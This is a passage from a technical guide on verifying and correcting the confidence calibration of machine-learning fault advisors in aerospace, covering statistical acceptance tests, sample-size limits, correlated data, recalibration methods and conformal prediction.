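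The criterion also has to specify the population of cases it applies to. If the advisor is wrong in 3% of the valve diagnoses and 15% of the sensor diagnoses it shows at 95% confidence, its overall error rate at that level depends on the mix. The rate is 4.2% when nine in ten are valve diagnoses and 9% when half are. If the first mix is the one seen in service, the advisor is slightly underconfident there, but it could fail on a test set with equal numbers of each, which is convenient to generate in a simulator.

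The next choice is the tolerance, the gap between confidence and accuracy that the criterion allows. The limit on overconfidence should be strict at 95% confidence, where crews are least likely to check the diagnosis. A tolerance of two percentage points there would let the error rate rise from 5% to 7%, which is 40% more wrong diagnoses than the display implies. Underconfidence at lower levels mostly leads the crew to make an unnecessary check, so its limit can be looser.

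A requirement for the fault advisor might read:

> At least 93% of the diagnoses displayed at 95% shall name the fault that inspection confirms. This applies to engine start, steady burn and shutdown within the operational design domain (the stated conditions in which the advisor is meant to work), with faults in the proportions expected in service. The supplier shall test 1,250 diagnoses displayed at 95%, each from a different firing and none used in development. The advisor passes if no more than 72 are wrong. Even then, it fails if the test shows with 95% confidence that accuracy at the 60% or 80% level is more than 10 points above the displayed figure, or if the advisor displays fewer than half of its diagnoses at 95%.

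The supplier has to prove that the advisor is not too overconfident, but underconfidence counts against the advisor only if the test demonstrates it. The last condition excludes a display that always shows the average accuracy. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) also points out this loophole. Nearly all of the 1,250 firings would have to be simulated, so the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

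### Testing whether chance explains the gap

Even a perfectly calibrated advisor will rarely make exactly 30 errors in 600. To find out how far chance alone can move the result, engineers can use a resampling test that Silva Filho and colleagues set out in detail. For the 1,000 example advisories, with ECE as the measure, it works like this:

1. Calculate ECE from the real outcomes, which gives 0.035.
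2. Keep every displayed confidence as it is, but discard the real outcomes and draw new ones at random. A diagnosis shown at 95% comes out right with probability 95%, one shown at 80% with probability 80%, and so on. The new outcomes are what a perfectly calibrated advisor could have produced.
3. Calculate ECE again from the new outcomes.
4. Repeat the last two steps a thousand times or more.
5. Count how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one. This fraction is the p-value.

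The simulated values average 0.014, and only about 2 in 1,000 reach 0.035, so chance is a poor explanation for the advisor's result. Silva Filho and colleagues ran the test on their 30-case example, which had a classwise ECE of 0.18, and obtained a p-value of 0.016. Engineers test the whole list of probabilities by redrawing the true fault from it.

The test works with any measure, but the choice of measure affects the result. If engineers instead count errors among the 600 diagnoses shown at 95% confidence, a calibrated component would produce 54 or more with a probability of about 3 in 100,000. Engineers can calculate this without simulation because the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

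A smaller test gives a much less certain answer. With 60 diagnoses shown at 95% confidence, a calibrated advisor makes 3 errors on average, but it makes 5 or more about 18% of the time. Five errors in 60 is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, even though the 8.3% error rate is close to the 9% that was decisive in the larger test.

### Why "not rejected" does not mean "calibrated"

The resampling test assumes that the advisor is calibrated (the null hypothesis) and rejects that assumption only if it would make the data very unlikely, conventionally less than 5% likely. Otherwise the assumption stands, but it has not been shown to be true. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) states that a test which doesn't reject calibration has only failed to find significant evidence against it. The paper adds that one may then use the classifier as if it were calibrated until contrary evidence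 appears. That may be sensible for sorting photographs, but for an engine that evidence could come from an accident.

The ordinary test often misses poor calibration when there are few cases. With 60 cases, it rejects calibration only if there are 7 or more errors. An advisor with a true error rate of 9% makes fewer than 7 errors, and so passes, 71% of the time. A supplier with a bad advisor therefore has an incentive to collect as little data as possible.

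Large tests, by contrast, can reject a component for a trivial calibration error. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a large enough sample will inevitably lead to rejection, because real data never match a theoretical distribution exactly. With a million cases at a stated confidence of 95%, the test would almost certainly reject an advisor whose true error rate is 5.1% instead of 5%, a difference no crew would care about.

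A tolerance solves the second problem but not the first. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) proposes a test for numerical estimates that accepts a model unless there is evidence that its intervals contain the truth less often than their stated level minus a tolerance chosen by engineers. The paper calls this a one-sided equivalence test, but it still starts by assuming that the model is good enough. With a tolerance of two percentage points and 60 cases, the test would reject the advisor only if it made 9 or more errors, so an advisor with a 9% error rate would pass 91% of the time.

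Some tests are also lenient by construction. Chatterjee and Barber give a version of their ranking test whose false alarm rate is guaranteed for any sample size, but they note that such guarantees often make a test conservative, so it misses real miscalibration. Here "conservative" means cautious about rejecting the component, the opposite of what a safety engineer would usually mean.

### Reversing the burden of proof

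The remedy is to assume that the advisor is unacceptable, with a true error rate above 7%, and to pass it only if the data are strong evidence against this. Quality engineers call the chance that a good product fails the producer's risk, and the chance that a bad one passes the consumer's risk. The ordinary test limits the producer's risk to 5%, but its consumer's risk depends on the sample size. The reversed test limits the consumer's risk to 5%, and the supplier has to collect enough data to keep the producer's risk low.

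An upper confidence bound gives the same answer in a more readable form. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the highest true error rate at which a test would still produce this few errors or fewer at least 5% of the time. For 54 errors in 600, it is 11.2%, above the 7% limit. The corresponding lower bound is 7.2%, also above the limit, so the advisor fails whether the test requires evidence that its error rate is within the limit or evidence that it is over.

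The two approaches give very different results with small samples:

| Cases shown at 95% | Test | Passes with | Chance that a calibrated advisor passes | Chance that an advisor with 9% errors passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | ordinary | up to 6 errors | 97% | 71% |
| 60 | reversed, 7% limit | no errors | 5% | 0.3% |
| 600 | ordinary | up to 39 errors | 96% | 2% |
| 600 | reversed, 7% limit | up to 31 errors | 62% | under 0.1% |
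| 1,250 | reversed, 7% limit | up to 72 errors | 90% | under 0.1% |

The 1,250 cases in the sample requirement come from the last row. With 600 cases, a perfectly calibrated advisor would fail more than a third of the time, and few suppliers would accept that risk. Halving the tolerance to one point would roughly quadruple the number of cases needed.

Ruling out underconfidence as well would require a second test of the same kind, with a limit on the other side. Together, the two tests form an equivalence test, which the advisor passes only if the data show that its true accuracy lies within the agreed band. The same arithmetic works for numerical estimates, counting intervals that miss the true value instead of wrong diagnoses.

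For components with a continuous confidence score, *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for constructing a band that has a 95% probability of containing the whole curve of true accuracy against confidence. The method assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so the accuracy over any run of neighbouring scores limits how high the curve can be at lower scores and how low it can be at higher scores. The method calculates Clopper–Pearson bounds for every such run, adjusts them for the number of runs, and keeps the tightest bounds at each score. If the band lies entirely within the tolerance, the component passes.

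In one example, models predict whether a baby will have a low birth weight. The standard Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed counts in bins, clearly rejects one model as uncalibrated. The confidence band for the same model includes perfect calibration at every score and is very narrow below 10%, where the predictions matter most. A doctor who saw only the test result might discard a model that is accurate enough to use.

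Dimitriadis and colleagues say the bands need at least 5,000 cases to be narrow enough to be useful, though they are narrower near 0% and 100% than in the middle. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) constructs similar bands for estimated averages of quantities. These bands could cover an output such as the expected closing time of a valve.

A finite test always has a grey area between a clear pass and a clear fail. Hu and colleagues define a "tolerant" test with two thresholds. It must usually accept a model whose distance to calibration is below the lower threshold and reject one whose distance is above the upper threshold, and it may do either in between. They show that no test on n cases can reliably tell perfect calibration from an error on the order of 1/√n, which for 10,000 cases is about one percentage point, up to a constant factor.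 In the sample requirement, the grey area runs from 5% to 7%, so an advisor with a true error rate of 6% might pass or fail. Both sides should know this before they sign the contract.

### How many cases a high confidence label needs

If the true error rate is p, the probability of n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. Engineers can rule out an error rate of p or worse, with 95% confidence, once this probability drops to 5%:

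n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing that outputs labeled "95%" are correct at least 95% of the time takes 59 error-free cases. A "99%" label takes 299 and a "99.9%" label about 3,000. A single error raises the last figure to about 4,700.

These are minimum figures, and they make the test look better than it is. An advisor whose true error rate is exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. To have a good chance of passing, it would need an error rate far below what its label implies, perhaps one in 10,000, which would make the label underconfident. A fairer criterion might allow up to twice the error rate the label implies. With a limit of 0.2%, a calibrated advisor needs about 13,000 cases to have a 90% chance of passing.

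For an error rate of one in a billion, the formula gives about 3 billion error-free cases. Failure probabilities this low are familiar in aviation, and the difficulty of testing for them was known long before the interest in neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. If the system fails at a constant rate, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Engineers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They would also need far more than one failure to estimate the rate reliably.

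Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined the obvious ways around this. One was to extrapolate the trend in the failure rate as programmers remove bugs. For one program with published data, the trend would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take 340,000 years of testing. Another was to run several separately written versions and assume that they fail independently. In one of their scenarios, engineers test such a system for 100 years without seeing two versions fail together. They conclude that it fails about three times in 10 billion hours, but the true rate is once in 10 million hours. Extrapolating a reliability diagram carries the same danger, because good agreement at 80% and 95% is not evidence about a diagnosis displayed at 99.99%.

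Their argument doesn't rule out testing calibration, because an ordinary test programme can verify an error rate of 5% or even 0.1%, and most confidence labels don't imply a lower one. It does mean that a display should not show higher confidence than the data can support. After 600 error-free cases, the limit is 99.5%. A softmax output of 99.9999% may be useful inside the software, but a project that shows it to a pilot is making an untested claim.

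The fault advisor needs less test time than a flight control system because it gives a diagnosis only when something goes wrong. Butler and Finelli note that the required test time shrinks for a system that receives inputs rarely and can process them quickly. If each test input takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. They set the slow case aside because such systems are not usually real-time systems, but the fault advisor is closer to that case. At a tenth of a second each, 1,000 processors could run 3 billion simulated diagnoses in under four days.

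Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit their paper from about 20 years earlier, which reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli. They agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but argue that other doubts then dominate, such as whether the test oracle (whatever decides that an answer is correct) is trustworthy. Running a simulator for longer cannot support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion if the simulator leaves out one real failure mode in a thousand.

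Littlewood and Strigini also object when readers credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, so they prefer to state each result as a claim together with the confidence in it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

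### Frames from the same flight

All the sample sizes so far assume independent cases, and aerospace data rarely provide them. Suppose a camera-based landing system records 100 approaches, each lasting a minute at 30 frames per second. That gives 1,800 frames per approach and 180,000 in all. But if low sun confuses the network in one frame, it will probably confuse it in the next one too. If the errors of two frames from the same approach have a correlation of 0.5, the data are worth

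180,000 / (1 + (1,800 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 200 independent cases.

With a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same approach, 100 approaches are worth at most 200 independent cases, however many frames each one contains. For outputs with a stated confidence of 95%, the standard error of the observed accuracy is then about 1.5 percentage points, but an engineer who treated the frames as independent would report 0.05 percentage points. Another 100 approaches would double the limit to 400 cases, while a faster camera would not raise it.

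Ignoring the correlation makes the ordinary test reject calibrated components far too often, because the independent redraws in the resampling test scatter much less than real approaches do. In the reversed test, it puts the upper bound too close to the observed error rate, so bad components pass too often.

The simplest safeguard is to use one frame from each approach, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. This is why the sample requirement specifies a different firing for each diagnosis. To use all the frames, engineers can resample whole approaches with replacement, recalculate the error rate each time, and take the bound from the spread of the results. They should not relabel an approach as "wrong" if any of its frames is wrong, unless that is the claim they want to test, because that event has a different probability from an error in a single frame.

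Simulated cases can be dependent in a less obvious way. If a simulator generates 1,250 firings from five valve-fault models by varying temperature and noise, an error in one model will affect about 250 of them.

### Wrong labels

A calibration test compares the advisor's diagnoses with a record of what was really wrong, and that record also contains errors. Suppose the advisor is perfectly calibrated at 95% but 2% of the reference labels are wrong. Almost all of the wrong labels fall on correct diagnoses, because most diagnoses are correct, and make them look like errors. The observed error rate rises to 6.9%, and the advisor's chance of passing the 1,250-case test drops from 90% to about 6%. Labels must be more accurate at higher confidence levels, since at 99.9% one wrong label in 1,000 doubles the apparent error rate.

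Label errors can also help a bad advisor pass. If inspectors see its diagnosis before they decide what failed, they may tend to agree with it. If an advisor is wrong 9% of the time and inspectors miss half of its mistakes, its measured error rate would be 4.5%, and it would pass about 98% of the time. Testing more cases would not fix this, because the inspectors would keep making the same kind of mistake.

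Inspectors should work without seeing the advisor's output. A second inspector should recheck the apparent errors and a random sample of the diagnoses recorded as correct. If the second inspector rechecks only the apparent errors, corrections can only lower the error count.

### Many comparisons and reused data

An advisor with 20 named faults and three flight phases has 60 combinations that engineers might want to test. If they test each at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated advisor will fail about three of the tests on average, and it has a 95% chance of failing at least one if the tests are independent. The usual correction is to divide the permitted false alarm rate, here 5%, by the number of tests. Lee and colleagues do this in their method, which repeats a test with different numbers of bins.

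With the reversed test, the correction isn't needed if the advisor has to pass in every group. An advisor that is unacceptable in even one group has at most a 5% chance of passing in that group, and therefore at most that chance of passing overall. But with many groups, a good advisor is likely to fail. One with a 90% chance of passing in each of 60 groups has about a 0.2% chance of passing in all of them. A realistic requirement therefore covers a few groups where overconfidence would be dangerous, with enough test cases for each. Results for the other groups are reported for information only.

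Repeated attempts are more dangerous because they make it easier to pass. If a supplier tests ten versions whose true error rates are all just above the 7% limit, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. This can happen without dishonesty, for example when a supplier trains a network several times with different random seeds and submits the one with the best test result.

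The same selection can happen inside a single model. In *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023) tested whether any weighted average of the networks in an ensemble is calibrated. The 5% significance level can't be divided among the possible weightings because there are infinitely many. Their test instead finds the weighting with the lowest calibration error and rejects the ensemble only if even that error is too large to be chance. Ensembles of deep networks often failed. But if engineers choose a weighting because it looks best on the test data, they need fresh data to confirm that it is calibrated before accepting it.

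The mathematical guarantees behind these tests assume that the model was fixed before anyone looked at the test cases. Once engineers have used the results to change the advisor, even just to decide which faults need more training data, those cases can no longer support the same claim. A project can keep a sealed test set, held by someone outside the development team, and open it once. If it expects to need two attempts, it can prepare two sets and allow a 2.5% consumer's risk on each. With a 7% limit and 1,250 cases, that lowers the permitted number of errors from 72 to about 69.

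### Miscalibration that no finite test can find

Even with independent cases, perfect labels and a single attempt, a finite test can't detect some kinds of miscalibration. Suppose the advisor displays a continuous score, and its true accuracy is about ten points above the score between 90.00% and 90.01%, ten points below it for the next hundredth of a point, and keeps alternating this way. These errors cancel inside any bin wide enough to hold a useful number of cases. More data allows narrower bins, but the accuracy could alternate over even narrower ranges.

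Lee and colleagues prove this for models with a calibration error of at least 0.1, assuming only that the gap between accuracy and confidence changes continuously with the score. If a test has a false alarm rate of 5%, then for any number of cases there are some such models that it misses at least 95% of the time, or negligibly less often. A test that ignored the data and rejected one model in 20 at random would do as well on those models.

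Detection becomes possible if the gap changes smoothly enough. The smallest calibration error that a test can then reliably find shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2s/(4s + K − 1))

where n is the number of cases, K the number of classes and s a measure of smoothness. If s = 1, which means that the gap can't change faster than some fixed slope, and there are two classes (right and wrong), finding an error half as large takes 5.7 times as many cases. If the test covers the whole list of probabilities for 20 faults, it takes about 2,900 times as many. That makes a general requirement for multiclass calibration almost untestable for an advisor with a long list of faults, and it is a strong reason to write requirements about particular displayed numbers.

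T-Cal, the test that gives the paper its name, reaches this theoretical limit. It uses a debiased calibration error. Its practical version tries many bin widths, which makes it slightly less sensitive. When Lee and colleagues applied it to the top answers of nine image classifiers, it rejected all nine. They then corrected the classifiers' confidences in several ways and tested them again, using binomial tests where a correction left only a few distinct values. One corrected version of a network was not rejected with an ECE of 1.84%, while another version of the same network was rejected with an ECE of 1.57%. A pass mark based on ECE alone would have favored the rejected version.

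Test data cannot confirm the assumption that a given component is smooth enough. Lee and colleagues think it plausible for common neural networks but expect it to fail badly for some decision trees, such as those trained on features with only a few distinct values. If the display uses a few fixed levels, engineers don't need the assumption, and halving the detectable error takes only four times as many cases. If a project shows a continuous percentage, its acceptance criterion should state how quickly accuracy may change with confidence and why engineers believe this.

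## Correcting a miscalibrated output and testing it again

Engineers can correct an overconfident advisor without changing its diagnoses. For the example advisor, the simplest correction is to replace its three confidence labels, 95%, 80% and 60%, with the accuracies observed in the test, 91%, 78% and 65%. This is a form of recalibration, in which engineers measure how reported confidence relates to accuracy on held-out cases (ones the advisor did not train on), then adjust the confidence reported with every later output to match.

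The relabelled advisor would still fail the sample requirement, because it would no longer show 95% confidence for half of its diagnoses. Its confidence figures would be more accurate, but it would make just as many mistakes. A project that needs more diagnoses that merit 95% confidence has to improve the component itself.

### Temperature scaling

Corrections for neural networks usually act on the raw scores that go into the softmax function. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed as a calibration method, divides all of them by the same positive number T:

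confidence in fault k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

With two candidate faults, the confidence depends only on the difference between their scores, called the logit. A logit of 3 gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−3), or 95.3%. Dividing that logit by a temperature of 1.5 reduces it to 2 and the confidence to 88.1%. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. Engineers normally choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out cases.

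The best temperature for the 1,000 example advisories is about 1.22, if each is treated as a two-way choice between right and wrong. It changes 95% to 91.7%, 80% to 75.6% and 60% to 58.2%, and reduces ECE from 0.035 to 0.018. The original 95% level is now within one percentage point of its observed accuracy. But the 60% level was already underconfident and is now more so, because a single temperature moves every confidence above 50% in the same direction.

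Dividing all the scores by the same number keeps the candidate faults in the same order, so the advisor names the same fault and its accuracy does not change. The ranking of cases from most to least confident also stays the same when there are two candidates, but it can change when there are three or more, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Suppose the raw scores are 2, 0 and 0 in one case and 2, 1 and −8 in another. The top confidences are 78.7% and 73.1%. At a temperature of 2 they become 57.6% and 62.0%, so the second case becomes the more confident. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on images, such reordering made little difference. Temperature scaling improved ECE but hardly improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

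### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling multiplies the logit by a and adds b, so it can correct a component that consistently gives one outcome too low a probability. Suppose the advisor gives a fuel leak a probability of 1% in cases where leaks occur 3% of the time, and 50% where they occur 75% of the time. Adding 1.1 to the logit corrects both. Temperature scaling can't correct the second case, because it only divides the logit, and the logit of a 50% probability is zero.

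Some software applies the same curve to the probabilities instead of the logits. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this version fits overconfident models poorly and makes a calibrated model worse. When the curve is applied to logits, setting a to 1 and b to 0 leaves a calibrated model unchanged.

Isotonic regression finds the step function that best fits the held-out outcomes, without assuming a formula and requiring only that corrected confidence never falls as the original confidence rises. Suppose ten held-out diagnoses, in order of increasing confidence, turn out wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, right. The algorithm starts with one step per case and merges neighbouring steps wherever accuracy falls from one to the next. It ends with steps at 0%, 50%, 67% and 100%.

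The top step is 100%, based on four cases. It will be 100% whenever the most confident held-out diagnosis is right, which is likely for any reasonable advisor. Isotonic regression overfits small data sets in this way because it can fit any rising pattern, including one produced by chance. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes the same trade-off between flexibility and overfitting.

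Correction methods with fewer parameters need less data. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) fitted several corrections to one image classifier using between 250 and 5,000 held-out images. With 5,000 images, temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.011 and a more flexible method gave 0.010. With 250, the figures were 0.024 and 0.035. Guo and colleagues (2017) reported an extreme case, in which they corrected a 100-class network using 5,000 held-out images. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%, but matrix scaling, which has about 10,000 parameters, raised it to 25.5%.

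### Which correction works best

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of corrections so far. It covers nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a trained model with a data set. In each experiment, the researchers fitted dozens of corrections on validation predictions and scored them on separate test predictions. They ranked the methods by the change in Brier score. A correction that uses only the model's output can't add information about the case, so if the Brier score falls, calibration must have improved.

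The table shows average changes for 832 experiments with two classes and conventional models on tabular data. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Correction | Brier score | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.002 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Platt scaling on logits | −0.003 | −0.008 | −0.011 |
| Isotonic regression | −0.002 | −0.018 | +0.162 |
| Relabelling ten equal-mass bins | +0.004 | −0.024 | +0.125 |

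Relabelling the bins reduced ECE the most but worsened the scores on both proper scoring rules. A team that chose its correction by ECE would have picked the method with the worst Brier score of the four. Isotonic regression had poor log loss, as one would expect from its steps at 0% and 100%. The average gains in Brier score were smaller than their uncertainty, and no method consistently beat the uncorrected model on these data. Image classifiers benefited much more. In 13 two-class experiments, Platt scaling on logits lowered the Brier score by 0.034, compared with 0.011 for Platt scaling on probabilities.

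*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five corrections on 21 kinds of classifier, using two-class tabular data. Beta calibration, a three-parameter method related to Platt scaling, reduced log loss by 13.7% on average and improved it in 67% of cases. Platt scaling improved it in only half of cases, and isotonic regression slightly increased log loss on average. Several of the strongest models seldom benefited from any correction. Part of the reason may be that holding out data for the correction left less for training, but the experiment couldn't separate that effect from the effect of the correction itself.

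*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared corrections on five models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Isotonic regression worked best for four of them, and temperature scaling failed on tree-based models trained with extra weight on the rarer class. The study used a single data set, but its results may be relevant to the engine advisor that Basora and colleagues designed, which also uses decision trees and deals with faults that are rare.

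For a neural network with a few hundred to a few thousand held-out cases, temperature scaling or Platt scaling on logits is the sensible first choice. Isotonic regression is worth trying with many more cases, or when the simpler methods can't fit the shape of the reliability diagram. If it is used, its highest output needs a cap below 100%.

### Widening intervals

For a numerical estimate, the simplest correction multiplies every stated standard deviation by one factor:

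s = √[(1/n) Σ_i (error_i / stated standard deviation_i)²]

In the valve-timing example, errors were 25% larger than stated, so s is 1.25. The stated 20 milliseconds becomes 25, and the 95% interval widens from 78 to 98 milliseconds. The method needs little data, but a single large error can change s substantially. If 99 errors are about as large as stated and one is ten times larger, s is 1.41, which makes every interval 41% wider.

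A single factor also can't correct an estimator whose intervals are too narrow during engine start and too wide during steady burn. Gharoun and colleagues describe a more flexible method that uses isotonic regression to map stated variances to observed squared errors.

### Ensembles and retraining

All these corrections give outputs with the same confidence the same new value, which is a problem when their accuracy varies with operating conditions. Suppose that, of the 600 diagnoses shown at 95%, 500 came from steady burn and 475 were right, while 100 came from engine restarts and only 71 were right. The advisor was calibrated in steady burn. Relabelling all 600 diagnoses as 91%, their overall accuracy, would make it underconfident there and leave it overconfident by 20 points during restarts.

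With enough restart data, engineers could fit a separate correction for that phase. Otherwise they have to change the component. One option is an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. Networks that make different mistakes tend to disagree on difficult cases, which lowers the average confidence there. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, ensembles of five networks improved the separation of right from wrong answers more than any other method they tried. Five networks need roughly five times the computing and memory of one, which matters on flight hardware.

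Ensembles also need calibrating. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, cite earlier work showing that an ensemble of calibrated networks can be underconfident. Suppose there are two possible faults, equally likely beforehand, and three calibrated networks that err independently each give a valve fault 80%. The true probability of a valve fault is then 98.5%, but the average is still 80%. Networks trained on the same data share mistakes, so the true probability would be lower than 98.5%, but the average would still be too low. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found this underconfidence in ensembles that forecast El Niño, and temperature scaling largely removed it. Engineers should therefore fit the temperature to the ensemble as a whole. Applying it after averaging can't change which fault is rated most likely. Fredsgaard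 and Schmidt applied one shared temperature before averaging, which can change the top-rated fault, and found that the two approaches performed about equally well.

Retraining takes the most work, since it can change every diagnosis and so invalidates earlier tests of accuracy as well as calibration. It makes most sense when the advisor lacks training data for some condition, such as restarts. Engineers can also change the training objective, and Gharoun and colleagues review several ways to do this. Label smoothing gives the correct fault a target of, say, 90% instead of 100%, so confidence above that no longer reduces the training loss. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network classifies easily.

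### Why the retest needs new data

If engineers relabel the three levels and measure ECE again on the same 1,000 advisories, the result is exactly zero. It would be zero for any advisor, however bad, because the new labels are the accuracies observed in those advisories. The labels also include sampling error, so the relabelled advisor's ECE would average about 0.015 on an unlimited supply of new cases.

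The data therefore need three separate parts: a training set for the network, a correction set for the temperature or other adjustment, and a test set that engineers use for neither purpose. All the data from one engine firing should go into the same part, because they are not independent. Guo and colleagues say that in practice the correction set can be the same one engineers use to choose the model's settings. This is risky when the set is small, because the chosen model will look slightly better on it than on new cases. The test set must stay separate either way.

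Before the retest, engineers should freeze everything that affects the displayed confidence, including the network, the correction and the rounding rule. Earlier results for the 95% level no longer apply, because a correction changes which diagnoses appear at that level. For example, after temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.5, a diagnosis needs an original confidence of about 98.8% to appear at 95%.

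The retest should also check each confidence level separately. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), Platt scaling cut expected calibration error from 0.157 to 0.039, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.032. But in one experiment, the maximum calibration error rose from 0.36 without correction to 0.46 with Platt scaling and 0.48 with isotonic regression. Small bins may explain some of the increase.

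### Conformal prediction

Instead of correcting the percentage, engineers can have the advisor display a list of possible faults that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Conformal prediction builds such lists from any trained model. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target of 95%:

1. Freeze the advisor and collect 999 held-out cases with known faults.
2. Give each case a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the advisor assigned to the true fault. A high score means that the advisor found the truth surprising.
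3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold. The position comes from 0.95 × (999 + 1).
4. In each new case, list every fault whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.88, the list includes every fault with a probability of at least 12%. An advisor that assigns 70% to a valve fault, 22% to a sensor fault and 8% to a power fault would display "valve or sensor".

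The proof starts by ranking all 1,000 cases, the new one and the 999 old ones, by the score of their true fault. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. Its true fault is on the list exactly when its rank is 950 or lower, so the probability is 950/1,000, or 95%. Ties can raise this probability but not lower it. The third step adds 1 because the new case is ranked too. Adding 1 also means that a 95% target needs at least 19 held-out cases, a 99% target at least 99, and a 99.9% target at least 999.

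The proof doesn't require the advisor's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, the lists get longer but the coverage stays the same. Recalibrating first can still help, and *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) found that it produced smaller sets.

The same steps work for numerical estimates if the score is the size of the error divided by the stated standard deviation. In the valve-timing example, the threshold would be about 2.45, giving an interval of plus or minus 49 milliseconds. This matches the widened interval above, but the method doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve, and one huge error barely changes the interval.

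The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases would not change the probability of the data. Independent cases drawn from the same conditions satisfy this assumption. Consecutive frames from one firing don't, and neither do simulated cases followed by real flights if the simulator differs from the engine.

### What the 95% is an average of

The guarantee averages over all new cases, so coverage can be low in a small group. For example, if one case in ten is a restart, coverage of 97% in steady burn and 77% in restarts averages to 95%. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes this average from conditional coverage, which must hold for each kind of input. According to *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022), no method can guarantee coverage for every conceivable subgroup, but engineers can choose groups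 in advance and compute a separate threshold from each group's cases.

The standard guarantee also controls only the mean coverage across held-out sets, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains. A project has only one such set, and an unlucky one gives a threshold that is too low, which reduces coverage for every later list. For independent cases without ties, the full distribution of coverage is known. If the threshold is the 950th smallest of 999 scores, true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 950 and 50, and it lies between 93.8% and 96.1% for nine out of ten held-out sets. With 99 cases, the range is 91.0% to 98.0%.

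A good average would not normally satisfy a safety requirement. Engineers can be 95% confident that true coverage is at least 95% if they take the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th, though this makes the lists somewhat longer. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects this reasoning to tolerance intervals, a much older statistical tool for predicting where a stated share of a population will fall.

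The retest adds its own sampling noise. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the exact distribution of the coverage engineers will observe in a finite batch. With 999 held-out cases and 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation of that coverage is about one percentage point, so an observed 94% does not indicate a problem.

### A percentage or a list of faults

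"Valve fault, 95%" means that 95% of the diagnoses shown with that number should be right. If the output is instead a list, such as "Valve or sensor", the 95% means only that lists produced this way should contain the true fault 95% of the time. The list doesn't give the probability of a valve fault, so a crew can't compare that probability with a threshold for shutting down the engine.

The promise about lists is easier to verify than the labels because it is a single proportion, every test case counts towards it, and it needs no bins or assumptions about smoothness. Suppose a project wants to show, with 1,250 cases, that the error rate is below 7%. Any 1,250 independent firings with faults will do for the lists. The 95% label requires about 2,100 because the advisor gives only 60% of its diagnoses that label. The 80% and 60% labels need separate tests, and a continuous percentage is even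 harder to verify.

However, operators may overestimate what a list guarantees. Suppose 700 of 1,000 lists name a single fault and 651 of those are right, while 299 of the 300 longer lists contain the true fault. Coverage is exactly 95%, but the single-fault lists are wrong 7% of the time. If the crew will act on single-fault lists without checking them, the error rate of those lists needs its own acceptance criterion, and verifying it takes as much work as verifying a confidence percentage.

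## Testing calibration when conditions change

Even a careful retest shows only that an advisor is calibrated for cases like those in the test set. Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that calibration describes a model on one distribution of cases, so a classifier is unlikely to stay calibrated on another. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop and test a model and the data it receives in operation.

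The danger can already be present in the test data. Suppose an aircraft version of the fault advisor gives 1,000 advisories at 90% confidence.

| Flight phase | Advisories at 90% | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 900 | 837 | 93% |
| Descent | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| Both | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

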